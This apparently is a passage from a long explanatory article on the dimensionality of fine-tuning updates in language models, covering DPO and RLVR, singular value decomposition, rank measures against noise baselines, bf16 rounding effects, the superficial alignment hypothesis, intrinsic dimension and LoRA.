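# How many dimensions fine-tuning changes in a language model, and which capabilities change with them

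## What is a fine-tuning update, and what would it mean for it to have many dimensions?

Fine-tuning is the further training that developers give a language model after it has learned to predict text. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that a model that only continued documents comes to answer questions, decline requests or work through mathematics problems. The update is the difference between the new weights and the old ones, and anyone who has both can measure how many independent directions it has. Researchers have begun to study how many of these directions fine-tuning uses and what each one does. Their findings are relevant to a dispute, ongoing since 2023, about whether fine-tuning changes how a model reasons or mainly how it presents what it had already learned.

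### Weights, activations and the base model

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Most of the computation consists of multiplying these lists by weight matrices, which are rectangular grids of learned numbers. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 32 layers, each with seven large matrices. Four of the seven handle attention, which mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one, and the other three process each token's list on its own. Multiplying a list of 4,096 numbers by a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns produces another list of 4,096 numbers, each a weighted sum of all the inputs. The activations differ from text to text, but the matrices stay fixed until someone trains the model again.

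Pretraining sets these matrices by training the model to predict the next token in a large body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the case documented in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The result is a base model, which holds a lot of information but has no consistent way of answering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how Llama 3.1 405B Base and Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned version of the same model, continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both named George W. Bush, but the base model went on to a senator, an executive order and facts about the calendar, while Tülu 3 gave the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

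The boundary between pretraining and fine-tuning has become less clear since the first chatbots. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and written-out reasoning in a 100-billion-token "midtraining" stage, before they considered the base model finished. A base model may therefore already have been trained on many worked solutions. In comparisons between training stages, "base model" means the model just before the stage being studied.

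### Three ways to fine-tune

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Each example pairs a prompt with an answer, and training raises the probability of each token in the answer, using the same next-token objective as pretraining. Lambert explains that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of this objective so that the model learns to write responses rather than user questions.

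Preference tuning starts from a judgement that one answer is better than another. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to turn their choices into a score. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its answers score higher, while a penalty keeps it close to where it began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers could pursue the same objective without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains directly on the pairs by minimising this loss, averaged over the data:

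L = −log S( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model from which training began. S is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer has gained more probability than the rejected one, relative to the reference. The constant β sets how much a given shift counts, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues also point out that pairs the model still orders wrongly change the weights more than pairs it already orders correctly.

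DPO can lower its loss while making both answers less likely, and Lambert says it does so in practice. Before training, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, if training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, the gap is 5 and the loss drops to 0.47. If the log-probability of the preferred answer instead falls by 3 and that of the rejected answer by 8, the gap is again 5 and the loss is the same. When both answers become less likely, some of the lost probability may go to responses that are not in the training data.

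The loss does not record why people preferred an answer. The two texts may differ in a fact, in warmth, in length, or in all three. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 took preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so the answers could differ in both accuracy and manner. A single label is especially imprecise for reasoning. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that one mistake in a long chain of steps leads DPO to penalise the entire output, including the correct steps.

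Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name. The model produces several answers to a problem, the program checks each one, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Lambert gives the example of adding all prime numbers below 20: a response that ends in 77 gets a reward of 1, and any other total gets 0. For code, the check is a set of tests that the model's code must pass. Tone doesn't affect the reward, but format can, because the checker has to find the answer in the text.

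When Lambert and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model, its score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 31.5 after SFT to 42.0 after DPO, and RLVR added only 1.7 points more. Most of the gain after SFT therefore came from DPO, although *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) sums up the stages as lessons in form, taste and judgement, with DPO teaching taste. The gain could reflect better mathematics or better adherence to the answer format, since many of the lowest scores in Lambert and colleagues' comparisons came from models that failed to follow that format.

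Tülu 3 and the reasoning version of Olmo 3 were trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Other recipes repeat stages, or train several specialist models and distil them into one. Subtracting a pretrained model's weights from the finished chatbot's therefore gives the combined change from several kinds of training. To study preference tuning alone, researchers need the weights from immediately before and after it.

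### The update and its singular directions

For any one weight matrix, the update is

ΔW = W(after) − W(before).

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, treat this difference as a patch that they can take apart, remove or move to another model. Llama 3.1 8B has 224 large matrices in its layers, so full fine-tuning can produce 224 separate patches. (Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains patches that have only a small, chosen number of directions.)

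Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into simple pieces, ordered by strength:

ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece is a singular direction. The vector vᵢ is the pattern in the incoming activations that the piece responds to, uᵢ is the pattern it adds to the output, and the singular value σᵢ sets the strength of the effect. For an input x, the update changes the output by the sum of σᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ over all the pieces, where vᵢ·x measures how much of vᵢ the input contains. The v's are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's.

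A matrix with two rows and two columns is enough to show this:

```
ΔW  =  | 0.3   0.3 |  =  | 0.3  0.3 |  +  | 0.0   0.0 |
       | 0.1  −0.1 |     | 0.0  0.0 |     | 0.1  −0.1 |
```

The stronger piece has a singular value of about 0.42. It responds to the sum of the two inputs and changes only the first output. The weaker piece, at about 0.14, responds to the difference between the inputs and changes only the second output. The update therefore adds (0.6, 0) to the result for an input of (1, 1), and (0, 0.2) for an input of (1, −1). An input of (1, 0) contains some of both patterns, so both pieces contribute.

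This update has full rank because both its singular values are above zero, and a matrix of this shape can have no more than two. Its energy, the sum of the squared singular values, is 0.20, and the stronger direction accounts for 0.18 of that. The update therefore has two dimensions by rank, but a single direction holds 90 per cent of its energy. The same ambiguity arises in a matrix with thousands of directions.

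The decomposition also returns perpendicular directions for any matrix, even one filled with random numbers, so the existence of a direction isn't evidence that it has a function. Zhang and colleagues call the strongest few directions the head of an update and the rest its tail. They use these names only to describe position in the ordering, and any link to behaviour has to be established by experiments.

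### Directions in weights and directions in activations

Researchers also speak of directions in a model's activations, which are different from directions in its weights. An activation direction is a pattern in the numbers that the model computes while it processes a text. For instance, friendly and curt replies might differ along one such direction. A steering vector is an activation direction that experimenters add to the activations at a chosen layer to change the model's behaviour. In the simplest case, they add the same amount of it for every text.

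A singular direction of an update adds its output pattern uᵢ in proportion to how much of vᵢ the input contains. In the example above, a steering vector of (0.6, 0) would add the same shift to every output, whereas the update adds that shift for the input (1, 1) and leaves the first output unchanged for (1, −1).

How much a direction matters depends on how often ordinary text produces activations along vᵢ as well as on its singular value, so a direction with a small singular value may matter more than one with a large value. Activations can also change in a layer whose weights stayed the same, because earlier layers changed its input. The number of directions that change in the weights can therefore differ from the number that change in the activations, even if both counts are correct.

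### A conjecture in three parts

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after preference tuning or RLVR. Most individual weights had stayed effectively the same, yet the updates were nearly full-rank, meaning that they occupied almost every available direction. Both can be true because a matrix with nonzero numbers along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else has full rank. Fine-tuning may also spread what it teaches over many of these directions, and different directions may correspond to distinct capabilities, such as choosing facts, chaining inferences or using tools. But these three claims can be true or false separately, and the rank measurement is evidence only for the first.

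Having many dimensions could mean that the update makes substantial use of many directions. Full rank does not establish this, as the small matrix example showed. A matrix of pure noise normally has full rank too, so *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares updates with noise.

*Different directions do different things.* To support this claim, researchers need to show that deleting different directions from an update harms the model in different ways. Suppose they delete one direction and the model gets worse at arithmetic, then restore it, delete another, and see the same decline. The model uses both directions, but they serve the same function, so this result would not support the claim.

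*Some of the directions change reasoning.* This could be false even if each direction had a distinct effect, since those effects might be limited to length, politeness and layout. Reasoning could also change through one dominant direction, without different directions having different effects. "Change" can mean two things. Zhang and colleagues describe a debate over whether preference tuning reweights capabilities already in the base model or creates new patterns of reasoning. A direction that made a model work step by step more often, using steps it could already take, would change reasoning only in the first, weaker sense.

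### Capabilities and style

*Fact selection* means choosing the relevant fact from those the model has learned. A model may have learned that Sydney is Australia's largest city and that Canberra is its capital. When asked where the federal parliament sits, it has to use the fact about Canberra. Rafailov and colleagues motivate preference tuning with a related case, in which developers want a model to have learned about a misconception that half the population believes, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the topic. A wrong answer alone does not show that selection failed, since the model may never have learned the right fact.

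*Logical chaining* means using the result of one inference in the next. Adding up the primes below 20 requires it. Adding 11 to a running total of 17 gives 28, adding 13 gives 41, and a mistake at 28 makes every later total wrong. A model that had memorised the answer, 77, would earn the same reward without any chaining.

*Tool use* means deciding when and how to call an outside program. For example, a model does well to use a calculator for 48,317 × 9,264 but should answer 2 + 2 directly. Ettinger and colleagues train one version of Olmo 3 to use tools by including examples of function calls in its SFT data. Part of the skill is learning the required syntax. A call with the wrong syntax will not run, so a model that knows when to use a tool can still fail.

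Surface style is whatever can change while the content of the answer stays the same, such as tone, headings or an opening pleasantry. For example, "George W. Bush" and "The president in 2006 was George W. Bush" differ only in style. Style and content are seldom this easy to separate in real answers. To illustrate format, Lambert contrasts a one-sentence reply about sleeping better with a long one full of headings and lists, but the long reply also adds advice about morning light and drinking less alcohol. Written-out reasoning is even harder to classify because it could be a habit of writing longer answers, but it also contains intermediate results, which are content and which the model may need to reach the right answer.

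In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which of its learned formats to use when it talks to people. If this is right, an update could have many directions with separate functions and still add no reasoning ability. How to test the hypothesis depends on what its terms mean. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" lack precise definitions, so supporters have relied on unrelated kinds of evidence and critics have exploited the imprecision.

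## Are preference-tuning updates really full rank?

Preference-tuning updates are full rank in the strict sense, or very nearly. But so is a matrix of random numbers, and updates from training on Wikipedia articles or even scrambled text come close. Researchers can learn about preference tuning from an update's rank only by comparing it with the ranks of random matrices and of updates from other kinds of fine-tuning.

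### Few changed weights, nearly every direction

Mukherjee and colleagues compared checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from training with seven algorithms. DPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO learn from preference data. PPO, GRPO and PRIME are reinforcement learning algorithms, which the models' developers had used mainly for mathematics and other reasoning problems.

The comparison treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. By that standard, 68.5 to 96.0 per cent of the weights stayed the same in the ten models of the main comparison. The DPO stage of Tülu 3 left 81.4 per cent of weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter model and 95.2 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter one. SFT left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. These shares depend on the tolerance. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, the share for Eurus 7B, a KTO model, falls from 96 to 72 per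 cent.

Mukherjee and colleagues then averaged the rank of the update matrices in each of four models. The average was 99.8 per cent of the maximum for the DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B and 99.2 per cent for a Llama 3 8B model after KTO. For two models trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, it was 99.5 per cent (PRIME) and 99.4 per cent (GRPO). The changes were spread about equally across all layers except the small normalisation layers, which rescale activations and hardly changed.

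An update can be full rank even if it changes few weights. A diagonal matrix with one nonzero entry in every row is full rank, and these updates had far more nonzero entries than that. If 81.4 per cent of the entries in a matrix with 4,096 columns stay the same, each row has about 760 changed entries on average.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training only the weights that had changed would be enough. They went back to the starting model and repeated the training with all the other weights frozen. In the repeated run, 94.0 per cent of the final weights equalled those of the original run for DPO, and 90.5 per cent for PRIME. All of them matched within a tolerance of 0.0001, but this test is lenient because any weight that moved less than that in both runs would pass. Average scores rose slightly, from 40.3 to 41.9 on five reasoning and knowledge tests for DPO, and from 69.8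 to 72.2 on a set of mathematics problems for PRIME. Training therefore doesn't need to change most individual weights. But the weights it does change still span nearly all the directions, so the result doesn't show that training can do without most directions.

Separate runs also tended to change the same weights. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed each changed about 37 per cent of the weights. About 60 per cent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 37 per cent expected if the changes were independent. When the runs used different data, 67 per cent of the weights that changed in the run with fewer changes also changed in the other, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance. Some overlap remained even between a DPO run and a PRIME run that shared only their starting model.

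Mukherjee and colleagues proposed that weights stay unchanged mainly because the training text is text to which the model already assigns high probability. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91 per cent of its weights unchanged, whereas DPO without a preceding SFT stage left only about 7 per cent unchanged. In a GRPO experiment, removing the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point made almost no difference (68.8 per cent unchanged without it, 69.8 per cent with it).

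### Five measures of rank

A strict rank count doesn't show how the energy is spread across directions, so researchers also use softer measures. In the definitions below, σᵢ is the i-th singular value, with σ₁ the largest. The share of the energy in direction i is pᵢ (σᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squares), and qᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values. The last column gives the value of each measure for a matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1.

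| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Number of singular values that are at least 1% of σ₁ | 100 |
| 90% energy rank | Smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the energy | 81 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ) | about 88 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | about 3.9 |
| Stable rank | 1 / p₁, or total energy divided by σ₁² | about 2.0 |

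The total energy in the example is 10² + 99 × 1² = 199, of which the strongest direction contributes 100. The threshold count includes all 100 directions with a cutoff of 1% of 10, or 0.1, but only one with a cutoff of 11%, or 1.1. Reaching 90% of the total energy, or 179.1, takes the strongest direction and 80 of the others, which contribute 1 each, so the 90% energy rank is 81.

The entropy effective rank is high because it uses singular values without squaring them, so the strongest direction counts for only 10/109 of the total, about 9 per cent. The entropy is 4.48, which gives an effective rank of exp(4.48), or about 88. The participation ratio uses each direction's share of the sum of squared singular values. The squares of these shares add up to about 0.255, nearly all from the strongest direction, so the ratio is 1/0.255, or about 3.9. The stable rank is 199/100, or 1.99.

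If all 100 singular values were equal, every measure would give 100, apart from the 90% energy rank, which would give 90. The measures disagree only when the energy is uneven, and they differ in how much they emphasise the strongest directions. Three of them are closely related through one formula,

R(α) = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)).

R(α) equals the number of nonzero directions at α = 0 and the participation ratio at α = 2, and it approaches the stable rank as α goes to infinity. Because R(α) never increases with α, the stable rank can't exceed the number of nonzero directions, so finding that it is lower is not informative by itself.

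### What noise looks like

The result for a random matrix provides a reference point. For a matrix of independent random numbers with m rows and n columns, the stable rank is close to

mn / (√m + √n)².

A square matrix of noise therefore has a stable rank of about a quarter of its maximum, or 1,024 for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Its threshold count is almost 100 per cent. Altaf, in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, applied all five measures to updates and to noise of the same shape. He fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, and for noise he used the difference between two random initialisations of the same model.

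Altaf trained each model in four ways, with the same number of tokens each time: SFT on 10,000 instructions and answers, and plain next-token training on Wikipedia articles, on Python code, and on Wikipedia articles with each article's words shuffled. For Qwen, he also ran DPO from the SFT model on 10,000 pairs of answers, then repeated that run with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. The repeat used the same prompts, answers and amount of training, but its labels contained no overall preference to learn.

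These are the averages for Qwen, as fractions of the maximum rank:

| Matrix | Threshold count | Entropy effective rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT update | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.541 | 0.381 | 0.097 |
| Wikipedia update | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.531 | 0.365 | 0.093 |
| Code update | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.543 | 0.374 | 0.094 |
| Scrambled-text update | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.440 | 0.202 | 0.042 |
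| DPO update | 0.966 | 0.810 | 0.536 | 0.295 | 0.053 |
| DPO update, half the labels swapped | 0.967 | 0.811 | 0.537 | 0.304 | 0.055 |
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.716 | 0.754 | 0.436 |
| Pretrained weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.178 |

The DPO update's rank is 3 per cent below that of noise by the threshold count, 13 per cent below by the entropy effective rank, and 88 per cent below by the stable rank. Its strongest direction holds 5.8 per cent of the energy on average, about ten times as much as in noise, yet more than half of the directions are needed to reach 90 per cent of the energy. Preference tuning therefore left a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones that together hold most of the energy. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes the same shape after RLVR, with one large singular value, a steep drop, and then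 a slow, almost linear decline.

### The same shape without the same lesson

Training Qwen on SFT data, Wikipedia or code produced nearly identical stable ranks. The ranks differed more on SmolLM2 (0.020 for Wikipedia, 0.025 for SFT and 0.034 for code), and a second run with a new seed changed each figure by at most 0.0003, so the differences are not chance variation between runs. But SFT falls between the other two, so a researcher could not tell from these numbers alone which model had learned to follow instructions.

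The two DPO runs test preference tuning more directly. On about 190 pairs outside the training data, the model trained on the real labels favoured the preferred answer 65 per cent of the time, and a second run with another seed reached 74 per cent. The model trained with half its labels swapped scored 51 per cent, which is chance. But the updates from real and half-swapped labels have the same size and nearly the same stable rank, 0.053 and 0.055, so almost none of the concentration came from learning the preferences. However, this was weak preference tuning of one small model. The loss averaged 0.69 over the first run, no lower than DPO's starting value, and stronger training might give the update a more distinctive shape.

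The direction of the updates did reflect what the model had learned. Altaf first compared the 16 strongest output patterns of each matrix, using a measure that is 1 when two sets of patterns span the same space. The real DPO run overlapped with its second seed by 0.28 and with the swapped run by 0.27, so this measure could not distinguish the swapped run from a second seed. But the measure gives the same value for an update and its exact opposite, and swapping a pair of answers reverses the preference the model is trained on.

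The cosine between two updates does keep the sign. It treats each update as one long list of numbers and is 1 if the lists point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. The cosine was 0.084 between the two real DPO runs, 0.040 between the first real run and the swapped run, and 0.001 between the second real run and the swapped run. The fairest comparison is between 0.084 and 0.001, because in both cases the two runs shared 16 per cent of their training pairs. Some of the agreement between the real runs may still come from those shared pairs, so the cosine does not isolate the effect of the preferences.

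The direction of an update also distinguished the other kinds of training much better than its rank did. Updates from two SFT runs with different seeds had a cosine of 0.189 on Qwen and 0.420 on SmolLM2, whereas the cosine between SFT and Wikipedia updates was 0.006 on Qwen and 0.004 on SmolLM2.

Scrambled text produced the most concentrated updates. Their stable rank was 0.042 on Qwen and 0.009 on SmolLM2, where a single direction held 21 per cent of the energy. A model can learn little from such text beyond which words are common, and Qwen's average loss on it stayed at 5.4, compared with 2.2 for ordinary Wikipedia text. Altaf tested whether the strongest directions push the model towards frequent words. In the last third of the network they did line up with word frequency, but so did those of the SFT and code updates, so the higher concentration remains unexplained. A concentrated update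 is therefore not a reliable sign that the model has learned something focused or sophisticated.

### Released models and rounding

Developers train the models they release for far longer than these experiments did. Altaf measured thirteen pairs of released checkpoints with up to 8 billion parameters: seven pairs of base and instruction-following models, three successive training stages of OLMo 2 1B, and three models with heavy further training on code or mathematics. The threshold count was between 91 and 99 per cent of the maximum in every pair. The stable rank was between 1.6 and 27 times lower than for noise, and the code and mathematics models did not differ noticeably from the instruction-following models.

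An accidental comparison shows that the stable rank depends little on what training did. The released OLMo 2 1B base model turned out not to be the parent of the released SFT model (the cosine between their weights was 0.00), yet the difference between the two had a stable rank of 0.077. After finding the actual parent, Altaf measured almost the same value, 0.080, for the real SFT update.

Rounding can also hide small weight changes in released checkpoints. Developers usually store weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than half that gap can disappear when the weight is rounded. The gaps are wider for larger weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) studied RLVR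 runs with a learning rate of 0.000003, which is roughly how far one training step moves a weight. For a weight near 0.02, that is about twenty times too small to change the stored value. At each step, about 99 per cent of weights received a nonzero training signal, but about 99 per cent of the bf16 values stayed the same.

Whether these small changes are permanently lost depends on the training software. Many systems keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small changes add up until they are large enough to change the bf16 value. If the only copy is in bf16, each small change is rounded away immediately. Altaf's first experiments kept only bf16 weights, and between 77 and 98 per cent of the weights never changed. He repeated all the experiments with 32-bit weights.

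Rounding is therefore another possible explanation for the unchanged weights that Mukherjee and colleagues found. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their own training in 32-bit precision, and the models performed identically but no longer had the unchanged weights. Rounding may also account for part of the overlap between runs, since it is less likely to erase small changes to small weights, and runs from the same starting model begin with the same small weights. A fixed tolerance also distorts the count. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, point out that a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged under a tolerance of 0.00001. When they adjusted for the spacing of bf16 values, they still found 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged after RLVR.

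Rounding can inflate a rank count as well. The first matrix below has rank one because its second row is half its first. Suppose that storage removes any change smaller than 0.15:

```
| 0.4   0.2 |   becomes   | 0.4   0.2 |
| 0.2   0.1 |             | 0.2   0.0 |
```

The rows are no longer proportional, so the stored update has rank two. In a large matrix, the same process can turn an update with few directions into one with thousands, most of them very weak.

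To see how often this happens, Altaf simulated the rounding error for each released pair and counted the directions that were stronger than rounding alone could produce. In nine pairs, at least 91 per cent of directions passed this test, but only 13 per cent did for the DPO stage of OLMo 2 and 3 per cent for the reinforcement learning stage after it. Both of those updates were less than half a per cent of the size of the weights, yet their threshold counts were above 90 per cent. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar high-rank noise from low-precision training in a robot-control model, where the top four directions of each matrix still accounted for most of the improvement.

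Tülu 3 is not among the thirteen pairs, so it isn't known how much of its 99.8 per cent is due to rounding. But the general finding does not depend on rounding. Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates for every algorithm they checked, and Altaf's 32-bit DPO update has a threshold count of 97 per cent.

### Does an unchanged rank make post-training superficial?

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used rank to defend the superficial alignment hypothesis in *Timber*. They measured the entropy effective rank of the weight matrix W itself before and after post-training, which here means all the training that turns a pretrained model into the developer's finished chat model, including SFT and reinforcement learning. The effective rank barely changed in pairs of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. For example, one attention matrix in Qwen3-14B had an effective rank of 935 both before and after. Wu and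 colleagues inferred that post-training is superficial because it largely preserves the directions of the original weights and the knowledge they hold.

This inference has a gap, because effective rank depends only on the singular values. Rotating all the input patterns of a matrix would make it respond to different activations but leave its effective rank unchanged. Effective rank is also insensitive to small updates, because adding ΔW to W moves each singular value of W by at most the largest singular value of ΔW. In the seven base and instruction-following pairs that Altaf measured, the update was only 1 to 13 per cent as large as the weights.

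Altaf confirmed the measurement, finding that post-training changed the effective rank of Qwen3-0.6B by 0.13 per cent and that of Qwen3-8B by 0.06 per cent. He then added random numbers to each matrix of the base Qwen3-0.6B, with the same total size as the real update. The effective rank changed by only 0.5 per cent, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, fell from 59.5 per cent to between 4 and 6 per cent. Some of the damaged models' answers ran past the length limit, but among those that finished, only 7 to 8 per cent were right, compared with 63 per cent for the base model.

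A model can therefore lose most of its mathematical ability while its effective rank barely changes, so an almost unchanged effective rank can't show that post-training left capabilities alone. The test doesn't show that post-training is deep, either. Across the seven pairs, random updates moved the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real update did, so the real update has some structure that the random ones lack. But that structure could reflect a change in style or a change in reasoning.

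Wu and colleagues also used effective rank to build an editing method called Timber. They built it because chat models are right more often than base models on a single attempt but tend to fall behind when each model gets many attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. To recover some of the base model's variety, Timber calculates the effective rank of ΔW, keeps that many of its strongest directions, and shrinks or removes the rest. Across seven models, the version that shrinks the weak directions raised the average score on five benchmarks by 0.4 to 1.7 points. On Qwen3-0.6B, it also improved pass@k on two hard benchmarks, and the improvement grew with k.

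The average gains depend heavily on single benchmarks. Most of Llama 3.1 8B's 1.7-point gain comes from HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, where its score rose from 75.7 to 82.4. Most of Qwen3-0.6B's gain comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

The effective rank of an update is close to that of noise, so the cutoff falls very far down the list of directions. In Qwen3-0.6B, the method leaves 98.9 per cent of the update's energy untouched. When Altaf applied the edit at the recommended strength and ran all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, single-attempt accuracy did not change (95 per cent interval ±0.8 points). Scaling the whole update down to about three quarters of its size, without selecting directions, raised accuracy by 3.4 points and pass@8 by 2.7.

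On GPQA-Diamond, Wu and colleagues found a gain of 5.1 points for this model, but Altaf found a gain of less than one point at each of three strengths. His intervals exclude a gain of five points but not one of one to three. He also used his own prompts and a shorter answer limit. Wu and colleagues measured pass@k in a mode with long written-out reasoning, which Altaf did not test, so their result on variety remains untested.

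Uniform scaling does not reliably improve performance either. On GPQA-Diamond it appeared to lower accuracy by about 3 points while raising pass@4, and Wu and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B deteriorated quickly once they scaled its update below 95 per cent. The size of an update clearly affects behaviour, but nothing in the experiments suggests that effective rank separates useful directions from dispensable ones.

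### What a rank figure can show about capabilities

The rank of an update to one matrix limits how many independent input patterns the update can respond to. If ten capabilities each needed their own direction in that matrix, the update would need a rank of at least ten. Full fine-tuning comes nowhere near this limit, since even the small Qwen model has matrices with 896 possible directions, and preference tuning puts at least a little energy into nearly all of them. A rank of 99.8 per cent of the maximum therefore leaves room for many separate capabilities, but it isn't evidence that any exist.

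Changing more dimensions does not make a model more capable either. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and combines them according to how well they score. The two methods reached similar accuracy, but the stable rank of the updates was 60 to 103 for GRPO and about 1,100 for evolution strategies. Most of the extra dimensions look like noise left over from the random search.

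Training can also rely on fewer directions than the rank limit allows. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, on three language-understanding tasks, raising the permitted rank of the LoRA update step by step from one to the full width of the matrix. The stable rank of the update rose much more slowly and stayed within a narrow range. Researchers can determine how many directions the model needed by limiting the rank before training, but not by measuring the update afterward.

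## How few dimensions are enough to fine-tune a model?

Several research groups have restricted a model's updates before training and then tested how much it could still learn. In some of these experiments, models made most of their usual progress with a few hundred trained parameters, and in one case with thirteen.

### Training along random directions

Let θ₀ be the list of all the weights in a pretrained model, which may have hundreds of millions of entries. Full fine-tuning can change each entry separately. A restricted version instead sets

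θ = θ₀ + Pd.

Here d is a short list of numbers that starts at zero, and P is a large grid of random numbers that converts d into a change to every weight. Training adjusts only d and leaves P fixed. Suppose a model has three weights, d has a single entry, and P is (0.5, −1, 2). Setting d to 0.1 changes the weights by 0.05, −0.1 and 0.2. Training can change all three weights, but only in these proportions.

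Researchers repeat the training with different lengths of d. The shortest length that gives a good enough score is the task's intrinsic dimension for that model.

Intrinsic dimension is different from rank. Changing a single entry of d adds a multiple of a random matrix to each weight matrix, and random matrices normally have full rank. A model could therefore learn a task by adjusting one number and still have a full-rank update in every weight matrix. So the nearly full rank of unrestricted updates is consistent with a small intrinsic dimension.

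Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied this method to supervised fine-tuning of RoBERTa and its predecessor, BERT. They looked for the fewest trained numbers that would reach 90 per cent of the score from full fine-tuning. On MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, RoBERTa-Large needed 207, including one per layer to scale the change to that layer, or 322 without the scaling. On QQP, a similar task with about a hundred times as many training examples, it needed 774.

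These figures are upper limits, since well-chosen directions might reach the same accuracy with fewer dimensions than random ones. But the 90 per cent criterion is lenient. If full fine-tuning reaches 85 per cent accuracy, the restricted model needs only 76.5 per cent, and guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task gives 50 per cent.

Intrinsic dimension also depends on pretraining. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 numbers for MRPC and 8,030 for QQP. When Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and tested it every 10,000 steps, the intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell as pretraining went on. The form of the training data may matter too. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports that good written-out reasoning lowers the number of parameters a model needs.

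### LoRA and the rank of each matrix

LoRA limits the rank of the update to each matrix. It freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update:

ΔW = BA.

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096. The product BA has the same shape as W, but its rank can't exceed r.

| Update to one matrix | Trained numbers | Share of full fine-tuning |
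|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 | 0.05% |
| Rank 64 | 64 × 8,192 = 524,288 | 3.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 | 100% |

B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. A rank-1 update responds to one input pattern and adds one output pattern, both learned during training. The random-projection method instead fixes the directions in advance but doesn't limit their rank.

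*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, tuning the learning rate separately for each. In supervised fine-tuning on instruction and reasoning data, high-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning. Lower-rank LoRA matched it at first but then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner it fell behind.

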